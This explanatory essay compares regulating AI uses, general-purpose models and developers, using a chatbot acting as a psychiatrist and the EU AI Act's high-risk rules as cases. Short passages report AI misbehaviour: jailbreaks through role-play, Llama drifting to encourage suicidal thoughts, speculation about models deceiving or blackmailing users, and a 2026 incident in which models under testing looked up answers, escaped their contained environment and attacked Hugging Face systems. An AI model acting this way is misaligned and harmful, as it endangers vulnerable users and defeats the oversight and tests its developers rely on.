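# Regulating uses versus regulating general-purpose AI models

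## How one model comes to play many roles

A general-purpose AI model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text, and often on images and sound, that can do many kinds of work without separate training for each. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. The same network can draft a contract, mark a pupil's essay, rank job applicants or talk with someone about their panic attacks. Under the legal definition in *Article 3* of the European Union's AI Act, which the European Commission publishes online, such a model is "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks", and other companies can build it into a variety of products.

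Most law on products and professions starts from a purpose. For example, specific rules apply to anyone who sells a device for measuring blood pressure or offers services as a lawyer. A general-purpose model has no single purpose, but a few lines of plain English can give it one, either for an afternoon or in a product used by a million customers. Lawmakers can respond by attaching duties to particular uses, to the model itself, to the company that trained it, or to a combination of these. Laws differ considerably in their triggers, which are the facts that make a duty apply to someone.

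### Model and system

The model is the trained network: a huge set of numbers, called parameters or weights, together with the design for computing with them. It becomes part of a system when someone adds a way for words to get in and out, usually along with instructions, filters and a store of documents to consult. Recital 97 of the AI Act, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede its articles, makes the same distinction. As quoted in *AI Act Documents*, it states that models "do not constitute AI systems on their own" and need further components, such as a user interface.

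The model's boundary is harder to define. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) reviewed 896 academic records and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found few definitions of "AI model", most of them borrowed from definitions of "AI system". Under their proposed test, the model consists of the network's design and any component of the system made up of trained parameters. This includes the weights and any adapter, a small set of extra trained numbers that a business can attach to adjust a model's behaviour. It excludes what the user types and the standing instructions that a business writes. The test is not law, and companies use the term more loosely, often selling a bundle of model, filters and instructions as a "model".

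This distinction mattered in September 2025, when a Shanghai court convicted the two developers of AlienChat, a chatbot app, of producing obscene material. Sun and colleagues report that the court blamed the developers rather than the underlying model, because components they had added at the system level had led the model to produce the material.

According to the European Commission's *Recital 100*, a system counts as a general-purpose AI system when the model inside it makes it capable of serving a variety of purposes. An ordinary chatbot is a clear example. The Commission considers AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps with some independence, to be typically systems as well, since they usually have an interface. They do not form a separate legal category.

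### Where a role comes from

A role is a function or identity that a model takes on through instructions, such as psychiatrist, recruiter or tax adviser. Every chatbot also comes with one role that its developer gave it in training. In the early phase, called pretraining, the network learns to predict what comes next in a vast number of documents. Many of these, such as novels, interviews and forum arguments, contain people talking, so the network has to be able to imitate those people to predict the text well. In later training, the developer favours the answers of one character, a knowledgeable and helpful assistant. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that this later training draws out the Assistant from the many characters learned in pretraining and refines it. This is a theory, and *The persona selection model*, a shorter account from Anthropic, the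 company that makes Claude, leaves open how much of a chatbot's behaviour it explains.

A model trained to be an assistant can still play other characters. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) instructed three openly available models to play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. They used five differently worded prompts for each role and asked the same 240 questions in every role, and another model graded how far each answer was in role. When the role was close to the ordinary assistant, such as a lawyer or a researcher, the models typically took it on but still identified themselves as AI. One answer combined "I am a language model" with an offer of legal advice. Lu and colleagues conclude that training ties a model only loosely to its default character, and that conversations with emotionally vulnerable users tend to pull it away from that character. In one staged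 conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama 3.3 70B drifted so far that it encouraged suicidal thoughts. This is a single case with an older model, but it is worrying for anyone who wants to use such a model to treat depression.

A business that builds on a model sets its role through the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before any user message. A system prompt might begin, "You are a psychiatrist. Ask about sleep, mood and medication, then suggest a diagnosis." Real ones can run to hundreds of lines. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (2026), a study of 407 leaked and reconstructed prompts from 62 vendors, found that operational detail took up far more of the text than values or refusals did.

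Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026), in *Who Controls the Conversation?*, describe an order of authority among instructions. The developer's basic rules rank highest, the business's system prompt works within them, and the user's requests rank below both. They also collected 1,309 system prompts. Sampedro Mazon, Yoon and Saad (2026) note in *What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?* that over 90% of these contain instructions on role or identity. However, about 85% of the collection came from single-purpose chatbots on platforms where users write the instructions, so the figure may reflect amateurs' prompts more than companies' prompts.

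Amateurs also set roles. OpenAI's CustomGPTs, for example, let a user write the instructions for a chatbot that other people can talk to. The user gives the chatbot a name, an occupation and a manner, and the platform adds this text to the start of every conversation. Neumann and colleagues call such users "novice developers" and point out that their instructions are still subject to rules from the platform and the model's developer, which these users can neither read nor change. People who talk to the chatbot usually see neither the instructions nor the rules.

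Anyone can also give a model a role by asking. If a user types "Act as my psychiatrist" into a general chatbot, the role may last for one conversation without anyone creating a product for it.

None of these steps has to change the model once training is over. A system prompt, a character description and a typed request are all input, and they leave the weights unchanged. The same copy of the model can serve a depressed patient and a chess club at the same time. A business can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples of the role, and this does change the weights. But fine-tuning requires data for each role, and plain instructions are often enough. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues compared written role instructions with a more invasive method, which pushes the model's internal state towards an occupation while it is answering. On two small open models, the invasive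 method by itself did no better than the written instructions. With the written instructions, however, the role faded over conversations of 30 turns.

Because the instruction is only text, its author can also rewrite it at any time. Neumann and colleagues traced the edits that xAI made to one of the system prompts for its chatbot Grok during one week in July 2025. The company deleted a line that encouraged politically incorrect claims and put a similar one back three days later. It then removed a passage on vulgarity and dry humour and told the chatbot to reason independently of Elon Musk's stated beliefs. By the end of the week, these edits had made Grok noticeably different without any retraining.

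### A product with one task

When a bank commissions a tool to predict which borrowers will default, by contrast, the developers begin with the task. It determines the data they need, which are past loans with a record of who repaid. Those records also give them a way to test the tool, by running it on loans they held back and counting the errors. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, observe that such a test has an obvious target and a bounded range of inputs, and that a second evaluator can repeat it and expect the same result. They acknowledge that this picture is simplified, because developers sometimes adapt a one-task model to a related task, though more often they rebuild it.

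Psychiatric software can take this form too. In November 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) presented its outside advisers with a hypothetical product, described in *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025). It is a prescription therapy program, built on a language model, for adults aged 22 and over who have major depressive disorder and are not currently in therapy. This intended use determines whom the maker recruits for a trial, what the trial measures (whether their depression lifts), and what the maker prints on the label. The FDA then asked its advisers to consider what would happen if the maker dropped the prescription requirement, let the program diagnose as well as treat, widened it to several conditions, or offered it to children. Each change would extend the product to people or conditions outside the original trial,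 so each raises the question of evidence again.

With a general-purpose model the order is reversed, because the developer trains the model before other people find tasks for it. Developers test their models, for instance on benchmarks of reasoning or language understanding, but Wang and colleagues think these scores are often only weakly linked to performance in a particular job, partly because prompts and fine-tuning can make the same model behave very differently. The developer also can't name a patient group on a label until somebody downstream, meaning later in the chain from the developer to the person affected, decides who the patients are.

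### The people in the chain

The developer trains the model, and a downstream business builds a system on it. A platform may host characters or applications that others have made. The user types into the system, and the affected person experiences the consequences. The user and the affected person are often the same, but a nurse may type in a patient's history, and a recruiter may enter the CV of an applicant who never learns of it. One company can also have several roles. OpenAI, for example, trains models and runs ChatGPT.

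The AI Act calls some of these people providers and deployers. Under the European Commission's published definitions, a provider is anyone who develops a model or system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. A deployer is anyone who uses a system under their own authority, except for personal, non-professional use.

The chain is awkward for lawyers because different companies hold the knowledge and the control. The developers of a one-task tool often work closely with the customer, so both can foresee most of what might go wrong. Wang and colleagues argue that a general-purpose developer is much further from the eventual harm and cannot foresee many of the uses. The downstream business knows the use but may know little about the model. Wang and colleagues still do not excuse the developer, because there are only a few such companies and they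 keep control over the core of what they release.

The law can impose duties on these people before any harm occurs, or hold them liable afterwards. A duty might be to run a trial, keep records, warn users or have a human check the output, and neglecting it is a breach even if nobody is hurt. For liability, an injured person or their family goes to court, which decides who pays. Duties only work if people can tell in advance that they owe them, which is difficult when the role may be three lines of text that somebody wrote this morning. A court has the facts in front of it, but its decision comes too late for a patient who has killed himself, and Wang and colleagues accept that remedies after the event may be inadequate where the damage is irreversible. Liability also usually depends on whether the defendant could have foreseen the harm. In Wang and colleagues' example, telephone makers are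 not liable for crimes that people organise over the phone.

### A psychiatrist by four routes

Suppose that one model, with one set of weights, comes to act as a psychiatrist. It can get there in at least four ways.

1. **A marketed product.** A company pays for access to another firm's model, writes a system prompt, adds an interface and a brand name, and sells the result as a psychiatric assistant. It chose the role, it advertises the role, and it can test the system before the first patient logs on. It did not train the model.

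2. **A workplace's use.** A clinic subscribes to a general assistant, the kind that offices use for letters and summaries. Before long its staff are pasting in case histories and asking for a diagnosis and a dose. The vendor never offered the assistant for this work, and the patient may not know that it had any part in the treatment.

3. **A shared user-made character.** Someone on a platform writes a psychiatrist with a reassuring name and publishes it, and strangers start telling it about their lives. The maker may be a hobbyist who earns nothing from it and has forgotten it exists. The platform goes on hosting it.

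4. **A private request.** A person alone at home asks a general chatbot to be their psychiatrist. Here the user wrote the role and is also the one who follows the advice.

On the private route, the chatbot may comply, or it may refuse because its developer or the business that runs it has added a safeguard. A safeguard is a measure that limits what a system will do, such as training to refuse, filters or monitoring. Safeguards can fail, and some users try to make them fail. A jailbreak uses typed input to get a system to act against its safeguards, and one familiar method is to ask the model to play a character. So a user may get an answer to a private request either by just asking or by working around a refusal.

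All four routes could produce identical advice, and if that advice tells a patient to stop taking lithium abruptly, it is equally dangerous on each. But the routes differ in who chose the role, who knew about it, who could have tested it, and who made money from it. These differences raise the question of who should owe what to whom on each route.

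## The arguments for regulating uses, models or developers

Lawmakers could protect the patient in this example by regulating the use, psychiatric treatment, whatever tool delivers it. They could also regulate the model, whatever people later do with it, or the company that trained the model, including its conduct before it releases anything. Real laws mix these approaches. The AI Act, for example, has one set of duties for systems with a high-risk purpose and another for general-purpose models. But each approach has its own advocates, who disagree about who can foresee a harm and who can stop it.

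### The case for regulating uses

The law punishes people who attack others with hammers, but lawmakers do not write separate rules on how to make hammers. Perault (2025) argues in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* that they should treat AI the same way. This is an investor's position, since Perault writes for a16z, a venture capital firm with money in technology startups. Perault's main precedent is the internet. American lawmakers put no duties on the protocols that carry web pages and email, but people who used them to break the law were still liable. Perault adds that rules on building models would fall hardest on startups, which cannot assign dozens of lawyers to compliance as a large company can.

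The argument for regulating uses has three premises: whether an output does harm depends on its context, existing law already covers most harmful conduct, and the maker of a general tool cannot foresee or prevent every bad use of it.

The premise about context is hard to dispute for most chatbot output. *Mapping AI Policy*, a primer from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), points out that the same ability lets a model write phishing emails and honest marketing copy. Similarly, a table of lithium doses is useful to a pharmacology student but may be dangerous to someone who is suicidal. The developer can't tell these people apart when it trains the model, but a clinic using the model usually can.

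Existing law gives weaker support to the case for regulating uses. Perault lists fraud, unfair trade practices, antitrust and civil rights, and notes that none of these laws has an exception for AI, though prosecutors may need money and technical training to enforce them. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) reply in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* that relying on such laws creates something like "technical debt", the programming term for the extra work that builds up after quick fixes. They argue that the US government adds to this debt whenever it relies on laws that earlier legislators wrote for other purposes and industries. Perault's examples also all involve someone who uses the tool against somebody else. A person who asks a chatbot to be their psychiatrist is both the user and the one who gets hurt, so a law that punishes whoever misused the tool would punish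 the patient.

The premise about the toolmaker appeared earlier in the 2024 debate over SB 1047, a California bill that would have placed safety duties on the developers of the largest models. Howard (2024), in *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety*, compared a model to a word processor, a calculator and a web browser, whose makers cannot ensure that nobody ever does harm with them. Howard, who runs an AI research company, warned that liability would leave such tools to big businesses with large legal teams, and proposed regulating the use of AI in risky fields such as healthcare instead. *Blenders Versus Bombs*, an article from the same dispute, similarly objected that no builder could guarantee that nobody would use its model to cause, say, $500 million in damage. According to *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a paper for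 the Carnegie Endowment, the final bill would have required developers to submit safety plans and take reasonable care to avoid catastrophic harm, but not to promise that their models were harmless. A developer could therefore have met the standard of reasonable care even if a stranger misused its model.

Regulation of uses can be light or heavy. In *The Solution to AI's Alignment Problem is Precise Guardrails*, Dhar and Sedoc (2026) draw on their experience of building a system of cooperating AI agents that values company shares. They conclude that the technology itself cannot provide hard guarantees of good behaviour, so they want guardrails around its use and the consequences, through both new legislation and monitoring by the companies. Perault would also regulate uses, but thinks most of the necessary laws already exist. Dhar and Sedoc's approach would therefore create much more paperwork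 for a clinic that uses AI than Perault's would.

One of the better replies concerns that paperwork. Ball and Ramakrishnan examine HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators seriously considered until March 2025. It would have required risk management plans and impact assessments for any AI system whose decisions could materially affect a consumer's access to services or opportunities, such as banking, healthcare or employment. The bill defined a decision so broadly that it could include the small choices leading up to a final one. An employer who advertised a job on social media might have needed an impact assessment, because the site's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. The employer in their example is a small business, which the bill exempted by their own description, but a larger employer would have had the same problem. AI has far more users than developers, so a rule on uses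 can easily burden more people than a rule on models.

### Why a general model is a difficult target

Wang and colleagues also recommend starting from uses, but their reasons have less to do with startups. They identify four differences between general-purpose AI and single-task tools, and think each should change how lawmakers regulate.

One difficulty with regulating general-purpose models is that their uses are so varied. Tools for hiring, credit scoring and tenant screening all help somebody make a decision about a person, so they raise similar worries about fairness, transparency and accountability, and a single law can address them. A general-purpose model can do this work too, but it can also write children's stories, legal documents and software, which raise worries about suitability for children, client confidentiality and security flaws. These uses have mostly technical properties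 in common, such as the size of the model and the computing power used to train it. Regulators like such properties because they are easy to measure, but they are poor indicators of harm. Wang and colleagues argue that rules based on them apply broadly but require little of substance.

Besides pointing out the weak link between benchmark scores and performance in a job, Wang and colleagues object to asking developers to test a model for harm before anyone has decided how to use it. SB 1047 would have required developers to assess whether a model was reasonably capable of causing or enabling critical harm. But how much harm a model does also depends on how people talk to it, how a business has set it up, and what the surrounding organisation does with the output. A commentary in Fortune (2026) extends the objection to agents, which use other software as tools. A regulator who certified an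 agent in advance would have to predict what it might do with tools that didn't exist yet. The commentary proposes continuous evaluation in real use instead.

General-purpose AI also brings in areas of law that one-task tools rarely touched. It can reproduce copyrighted text, invent libels, clone a voice for fraud, or help someone trying to make a biological weapon. Lawyers and officials have handled each of these problems for decades, and each has its own doctrines and experts. Copyright lawyers argue about originality and fair use, while biosecurity specialists try to restrict access to dangerous materials. Wang and colleagues fear that a single AI law would oversimplify these problems and leave out the people who know most about each one.

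Finally, the chain from developer to affected person is long. It now includes adapters, who fine-tune a model for a particular field, and integrators, who build it into an application. One company may do both, and the two roles are not clearly separated. A model can also cross borders easily, so a business in one country may adapt a model whose training would have been unlawful there.

These differences are a strong argument against asking a developer to certify its model as a psychiatrist, but a weaker one against placing any duty on a model. A developer may be unable to show that a future psychiatric product will help depressed people, but it can test, across many roles and wordings, whether the model tends to tell patients to stop lithium overnight. That test would be informative even though someone downstream could write instructions that change the result.

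Wang and colleagues would accept rules on the technology itself as a last resort, under three conditions: rules on use are demonstrably impractical, the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and the benefits of the rule outweigh its harms. For example, they suggest that the law might require image generators to have filters that block sexual images of real people, because users can make these images instantly and cheaply, and the images are hard to remove once they spread. They also consider rules on models where AI might help someone engineer a pandemic, since a remedy afterwards would be of little use.

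### The case for regulating models

Some dangers in a model carry over to every product built on it. LawAI notes that if someone can trick a model into revealing its training data, applications built on it can inherit the weakness. Some outputs, such as sexual images of children, are harmful in any context. The drift that Lu and colleagues found in conversations with vulnerable users may be another danger of this kind, since it could occur no matter who wrote the psychiatrist's instructions.

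Users and deployers would also struggle to find some of these faults. Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss the possibility that a model might learn to deceive people during training. A clinic that subscribes to such a model would have little chance of noticing, and might itself be deceived. Ball and Ramakrishnan think rules on use make little sense against a model that could blackmail or defraud its own users.

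A second premise is that the developer can fix once what thousands of businesses would otherwise have to fix separately. Supporters of this approach, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies*, argue that measures at training and release can reduce the risks of later uses. The Center for AI Policy, a campaign group, made a related argument in *Broadening AI Regulation*. It opposed leaving medical AI to medical regulators and airline AI to airline regulators, because people can misuse a general model across many fields at once and none of those regulators would be responsible for the whole. The group wanted a central regulator that would demand more of developers as their models became more capable.

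A third premise is that when someone privately asks a model to act as a psychiatrist, there is no downstream business between them and the model. If the developer runs the chatbot, it is the only company involved. If the person has downloaded an open model and runs it at home, there may be no company involved by the time the conversation starts. In that case, any protection the patient has must come from what the developer did before releasing the model.

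However, a law on models must first define which models it covers, and nobody has found a good way to do so. SB 1047 relied on training compute, the number of mathematical operations used to train a model, and set the threshold at 10^26. Legislators later added a minimum training cost of $100 million so that the bill would not cover ordinary models as computing became cheaper. The governor vetoed the bill in September 2024. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that at about the same time OpenAI released o1, which performed much better when it had more computing power after training to work through a question. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at coding and mathematics and almost certainly fell below the threshold.

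Counting the operations is also difficult. Regulators would have to decide whether to include work repeated when a failed training run is restarted from a saved point, and the computing used to produce artificial training data. States could decide differently, so a model could be covered by one state's law but not by a nearly identical law in another. Developers would also have a reason to stay just under the threshold. Wang and colleagues describe similar avoidance of EU rules on genetically modified crops. The rules covered crops altered by one laboratory technique, so seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation to induce random mutations, which may be no safer.

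A small model can also do serious harm in a sensitive setting, as Tech Policy Press' *Why Context, Not Compute, Is the Key to AI Governance* argues. That matters for the psychiatrist because a startup could well fine-tune a small, cheap model on therapy transcripts.

A legislature could instead cover any model with a specific dangerous property, such as reliably deceiving people. But then a developer that looked for deception and found it would bring itself under the law, which it could have avoided by not looking. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider this incentive perverse, especially while the public depends on developers for most of what it knows about such dangers.

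Even with a perfect definition, regulating models would be blunt. A developer that trains its model never to discuss lithium doses protects some patients on all four routes, but makes the model useless to a pharmacist. The danger may also come from combining models. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a company with a very capable agent that lacks knowledge of biological weapons and a weaker model that has it. Someone who combined the two could create a risk that neither poses alone.

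Most of this criticism is about how to choose which models to regulate, and it seriously weakens the case for compute thresholds. It does not refute the claim that one developer can fix a fault for everyone downstream, at least for faults that are unwelcome in every use.

### The case for regulating developers as companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that the law select which companies to regulate. They argue that legislators cannot list in advance the uses of a technology this general, and that models change too fast for any technical definition to keep up, whereas the leading companies are few and change slowly. They counted five to ten in the United States. Their illustrative text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on research and development of broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. Lawmakers could choose another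 sum, or count only spending on computing.

Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI regulation with the regulation of medicines and banks. A drug company usually cannot make a pill more dangerous after shipping it, so regulators can approve pills one by one. A failure inside a bank can turn a safe financial product into a risky one overnight, so regulators supervise the bank. Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers resemble banks in this respect. A thief might steal a developer's research secrets, or an employee might sabotage its safety systems, and a rule about a model's properties would address neither.

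Supervising the company also avoids arguments about when a changed model counts as a new one. A developer might have to report regularly on any major new capability or dangerous tendency in anything it is training, storing or running, regardless of how it distinguishes one model from another. The duties could be limited to disclosure, or they could extend to a chief risk officer who reports to the board, independent auditors, or even the constant inspection that nuclear plants undergo. Ball and Ramakrishnan do not choose among these options.

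In *Leashes Not Guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) support a similar approach called management-based regulation, which gives a company some freedom in how it controls its risks but requires it to show that it is managing them. They compare this to a dog's leash, which lets the dog explore but protects other people only if somebody is holding the other end.

Cyberattacks in the summer of 2026, which AI models carried out while their developers were testing them, have strengthened this position (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026). In one case, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills. The models looked for answers online instead of solving the problems, broke out of the closed environment meant to contain them, and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. None of the models involved in these attacks had been released to the public, so a law on medical, financial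 or other customer uses would not yet have applied, and a law that applied only on release would have come too late. MacCarthy and Beier conclude in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* that the law should also cover development and testing.

Ball and Ramakrishnan consider two objections. The first is that a company might split its spending among subsidiaries to stay under $1 billion. They reply that courts and regulators already know how to look behind such arrangements, and that there would be few firms to watch. The second is that dangerous capabilities may spread to developers who spend much less. They admit that they have no very good answer to this. They mention strict rules on using and possessing powerful models, which could threaten personal liberty, and heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure.

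They also deliberately limited their proposal to risks such as large cyberattacks, biological weapons and models that deceive their makers, and they do not suggest that it should replace all other regulation. A startup that sells a psychiatric assistant would spend far less than $1 billion. The company that supplied its model might spend that much, but it could guard its secrets and report every new capability while the assistant kept giving bad advice about lithium.

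In *AI Is Not A Product*, Leicht reaches a similar preference by criticising the habit of regulating AI as a product. Leicht argues first that product rules cannot weigh a harm in one field against a benefit in another. The general knowledge and teaching ability that make a model a good tutor for children may also make it a good instructor for criminals, and a developer can't easily remove one and keep the other. Second, product law tends to blame the user for misuse and the maker for failures in normal use, but an autonomous agent that has vague instructions, or that works for many people at once, fits neither case well. Third, some effects appear only when many products spread together. Leicht compares AI therapists and companions with smartphones, whose suspected effect on teenagers' mental health did not come from the release of any single phone or app.

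Leicht would direct policy at what goes into AI, including the companies, their computing power and who controls it. He is unusually frank that this means accepting some preventable harm in the near future, such as scams. Such harm is harder to accept in psychiatry, where it might be a death. The complaint about trade-offs is also less convincing in medicine, where regulators routinely weigh a treatment's benefits against its risks. But they weigh both for the same group of patients, and Leicht is right that this leaves out benefits to everybody else.

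### An early proposal to hand over the model

While the EU was drafting the AI Act, *To Regulate General Purpose AI, Make the Model Move* (Engler, 2022) suggested a way to avoid dividing duties between the developer and the business downstream. A developer that wanted to sell its model for hiring, medicine, education or finance would have to give the buyer the model itself and documentation of its data and training. The buyer would then be fully responsible for the result.

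Engler argued that a business can't properly examine a model it reaches only over the internet. The business sends in text, gets text back and pays by volume, so thorough testing is expensive and some kinds are impossible. If it had the model itself, it could test the finished product as often as it liked, remove parts of the model, or use other AI systems to attack it. Regulators would then have one company to deal with. Engler expected developers to resist because they preferred to keep charging for access and to protect their intellectual property.

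The proposal is appealing for a marketed psychiatric assistant because it would give the company that knows the patients the means to study the model as well, though a startup might lack the skill to do so. The proposal would also put copies of valuable models in many more hands, which conflicts with Ball and Ramakrishnan's concerns about theft. Engler conceded that it did nothing about "proliferation harms", which come from a model being widely available and include harassment and fake pornography. He thought it would probably make these slightly worse by encouraging developers to pass models around. The proposal also does not cover a private request for a psychiatrist, since there is no buyer to take on the responsibility.

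### Four disputed facts

Much of this disagreement is about facts, and the answers may differ from one route to the next.

Howard and Perault treat the developer as the maker of a tool with endless uses. But a developer that knows nothing about a particular clinic may still expect many people to talk to its chatbot about their depression. The argument for leaving the developer alone is much stronger if the law requires it to have foreseen the clinic than if it only had to foresee the conversations.

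It also matters who can control the role after someone has chosen it. The business that wrote a system prompt can rewrite it, a platform can delete a character, and a developer that runs its own model can retrain it or cut off a customer. A developer that has published its weights can't do any of these things to copies people have downloaded. Those who want duties on models assume that a developer's training will hold up against later instructions, and their opponents doubt it.

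The ability to test is split between the company that builds a product and the developer of the underlying model. The company with the psychiatric product knows which patients to recruit and what counts as recovery, while the developer has the weights and usually more technical expertise. If Wang and colleagues are right about the limits of testing a model alone, evidence about how the model performs as a psychiatrist has to come from the company with the product. But if a developer can find certain dangerous tendencies that persist in every role, it can test for them before anyone builds a product.

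Rules on uses are easier to apply when a regulated business stands between the model and the harm. A company that sells a psychiatric assistant clearly fits. When a clinic uses a general assistant, the clinic has professional duties, but the assistant's vendor never offered it for treatment. A platform that hosts a hobbyist's character is a business, but it may not be supervised by any health regulator. When a person uses a chatbot privately, the only business to regulate is the company that runs it, and when a person uses a downloaded model, there may be no such company.

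## When a provider's stated purpose triggers the EU's high-risk rules

Under the EU's AI Act, whether a system faces the strictest duties depends mainly on what its provider says it is for. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants takes on a long list of duties before any employer uses it. If the company sold the same model as an aid for writing poetry, it would have very few. The provider of a general chatbot may present it as useful for almost anything. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would treat that description as a stated purpose that includes high-risk uses the provider never mentioned.

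### Intended purpose and foreseeable misuse

Article 3(12) of the Act defines a system's intended purpose as the use its provider intends, including "the specific context and conditions of use". The evidence of that intent is the provider's instructions for use, promotional and sales materials, statements and technical documentation. The definition does not mention how customers actually use the system.

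The Act uses the term "reasonably foreseeable misuse" (Article 3(13)) for use outside a system's intended purpose that can result from ordinary human behaviour. Suppose a company sells a tool for scheduling job interviews, and recruiters start asking it which candidate sounds best. The company could have predicted this, but the tool's intended purpose is still scheduling, so the misuse does not make it high-risk. If a system is high-risk for some other reason, however, Article 9 requires the provider to assess the risks of foreseeable misuse along with those of intended use.

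### Two ways into the high-risk category

The first way is through product safety law. Under Article 6(1), a system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, covered by an EU law listed in the Act's Annex I, and that law requires an outside body to assess the product before sale. The European Commission's *AI Act* web page gives robot-assisted surgery as an example. A psychiatric chatbot could also qualify this way if it counts as a medical device.

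A system can also be high-risk under Article 6(2) if its intended use is listed in Annex III. The listed uses fall into eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Most AI in these areas is not high-risk, because Annex III covers only specific uses within each area. The Commission can add uses to the list only through a formal procedure.

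Providers must classify their own systems before putting them on the market. According to the European Commission, the classification does not depend on whether anyone is using the system yet or whether a person will review its output. The Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so a provider cannot avoid the high-risk classification by adding a human reviewer.

Article 6(3) does offer a way out for systems on the Annex III list that have little influence on a decision. A provider can use it if the system meets any one of four conditions:

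- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as checking an applicant's bar membership against an official register.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed, such as an exam paper that needs a check for ambiguous wording.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, such as a teacher's sudden run of low grades, without replacing the human assessment.
- It prepares for an assessment, for example by finding the legal provisions that an official will need when deciding on a benefit.

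This exemption does not cover any system that profiles people. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability or performance at work. This rule is hard to apply, as one of the European Commission's examples shows. An invigilator suspects a student of cheating in an online test and uses an AI system to confirm it. The system reports that the student's typing and mouse movements are consistent with cheating. The Commission would exempt this system because it improves on a completed human activity, though judging someone's honesty from their keystrokes looks very much like profiling.

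A provider that claims the exemption must write down its reasons and register the system in an EU database. National authorities can check the claim and fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules. A provider also cannot avoid them by splitting a recruiting tool into small modules that each look harmless. The European Commission would assess the modules as a single system if their combined output materially influences a decision about a person, and would apply the same principle to AI agents that work through linked steps.

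*General-purpose models and high-risk classification under the EU AI Act* lists the duties that apply before and after a high-risk system goes on the market: documented risk management, data governance, human oversight, testing and a conformity check. Its author, who writes as abeldantas, is a member of the AI Act Advisory Forum, a body of outside experts that advises the Commission. The provider of a recruiting tool would have to examine its data for bias, test whether the tool ranks women lower than equally qualified men, and design it so that a recruiter can understand and overrule a ranking. For most Annex III uses, the provider carries out the conformity check itself.

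### Which professional roles Annex III covers

A system that acts as a recruiter is clearly on the high-risk list. The European Commission reads "evaluate candidates" broadly, so a system that scores applicants or suggests a shortlist is high-risk even if a person makes the final choice. A tool that helps a candidate improve a CV may make exactly the same comparison between the CV and the job advertisement, but it is not high-risk because the candidate controls it and the employer never sees the output.

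Annex III also covers systems that schools and universities use to evaluate learning outcomes, decide what level a student should study at, or watch for cheating during a test. It does not cover a pronunciation tutor if only the student receives its feedback, or software that checks homework for plagiarism.

The high-risk list covers systems that assess a person's creditworthiness or give them a credit score. According to DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026), a law firm's commentary, the Commission counts bank accounts, mortgages and ordinary loans as essential services, but not premium credit cards or special loans for leisure. The list has an exception for detecting fraud, which the Commission reads narrowly. It does not cover systems that assess only companies.

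The entry closest to psychiatry is emergency triage. The European Commission gives the example of a chatbot that rates the severity and urgency of messages to an emergency mental health service, without making a clinical assessment or diagnosis. The chatbot would be high-risk because it provides a first triage and could misclassify someone in crisis.

Annex III's list of high-risk uses does not include most private legal advice. It covers systems that help judges research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case, and similar systems for arbitrators and others whose decisions have legal effects. The European Commission excludes tools for the parties and their lawyers because these people do not act on behalf of a court. A chatbot that advises a tenant to sue is therefore not high-risk under this heading, even if it uses the same legal reasoning as a system that drafts the judgment.

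Most AI talk therapy is also missing from the high-risk list, because Annex III has no entry for treating people. The nearest entry is emotion recognition, which requires biometric data such as facial expressions or typing rhythm. The European Commission does not regard inferring emotion from the wording of a text as biometric, though its example is about the tone of an article rather than a patient's messages. By the same reasoning, a therapy chatbot that uses typed chat would probably be outside the list, while one that infers sadness from a patient's voice could be inside it. This seems a poor way to separate dangerous therapy from safe, since either chatbot could give the same bad advice about lithium.

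Abeldantas says that Annex III covers cases in which a person is being classified, such as decisions about who gets a job or a loan. That fits most of the list and explains its gaps. A system that advises the person who asked is usually outside Annex III, however dangerous its advice, because it isn't judging that person for somebody else. The Commission must review the list every year and could add therapy, but for now a psychiatric assistant is high-risk mainly if it triages emergencies or counts as a medical device.

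### When a system is presented as good for everything

The Commission published its draft guidelines on 19 May 2026, more than three months after they were due. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026*, a guide from the compliance vendor Secure Privacy, notes that national authorities are likely to start from the guidelines.

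In paragraphs 10 to 13, on intended purpose, the European Commission restates the definitions and asks providers to describe the uses they envisage unambiguously, including each context if there are several. Paragraph 12 applies this to general-purpose systems. If a provider presents a system in its materials as broadly applicable and does not consistently limit it or exclude high-risk uses, the system's intended purpose "will be deemed to also ...". This applies particularly where the system's capabilities make those uses feasible and reasonably foreseeable.

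Excluding a high-risk use in the terms of service is not enough to avoid the high-risk rules if the provider's examples or general presentation promote that use. The European Commission wants providers to describe any limits "clearly, concretely, and coherently" across all materials. Under paragraph 13, the provider makes the assessment, supervised by national authorities.

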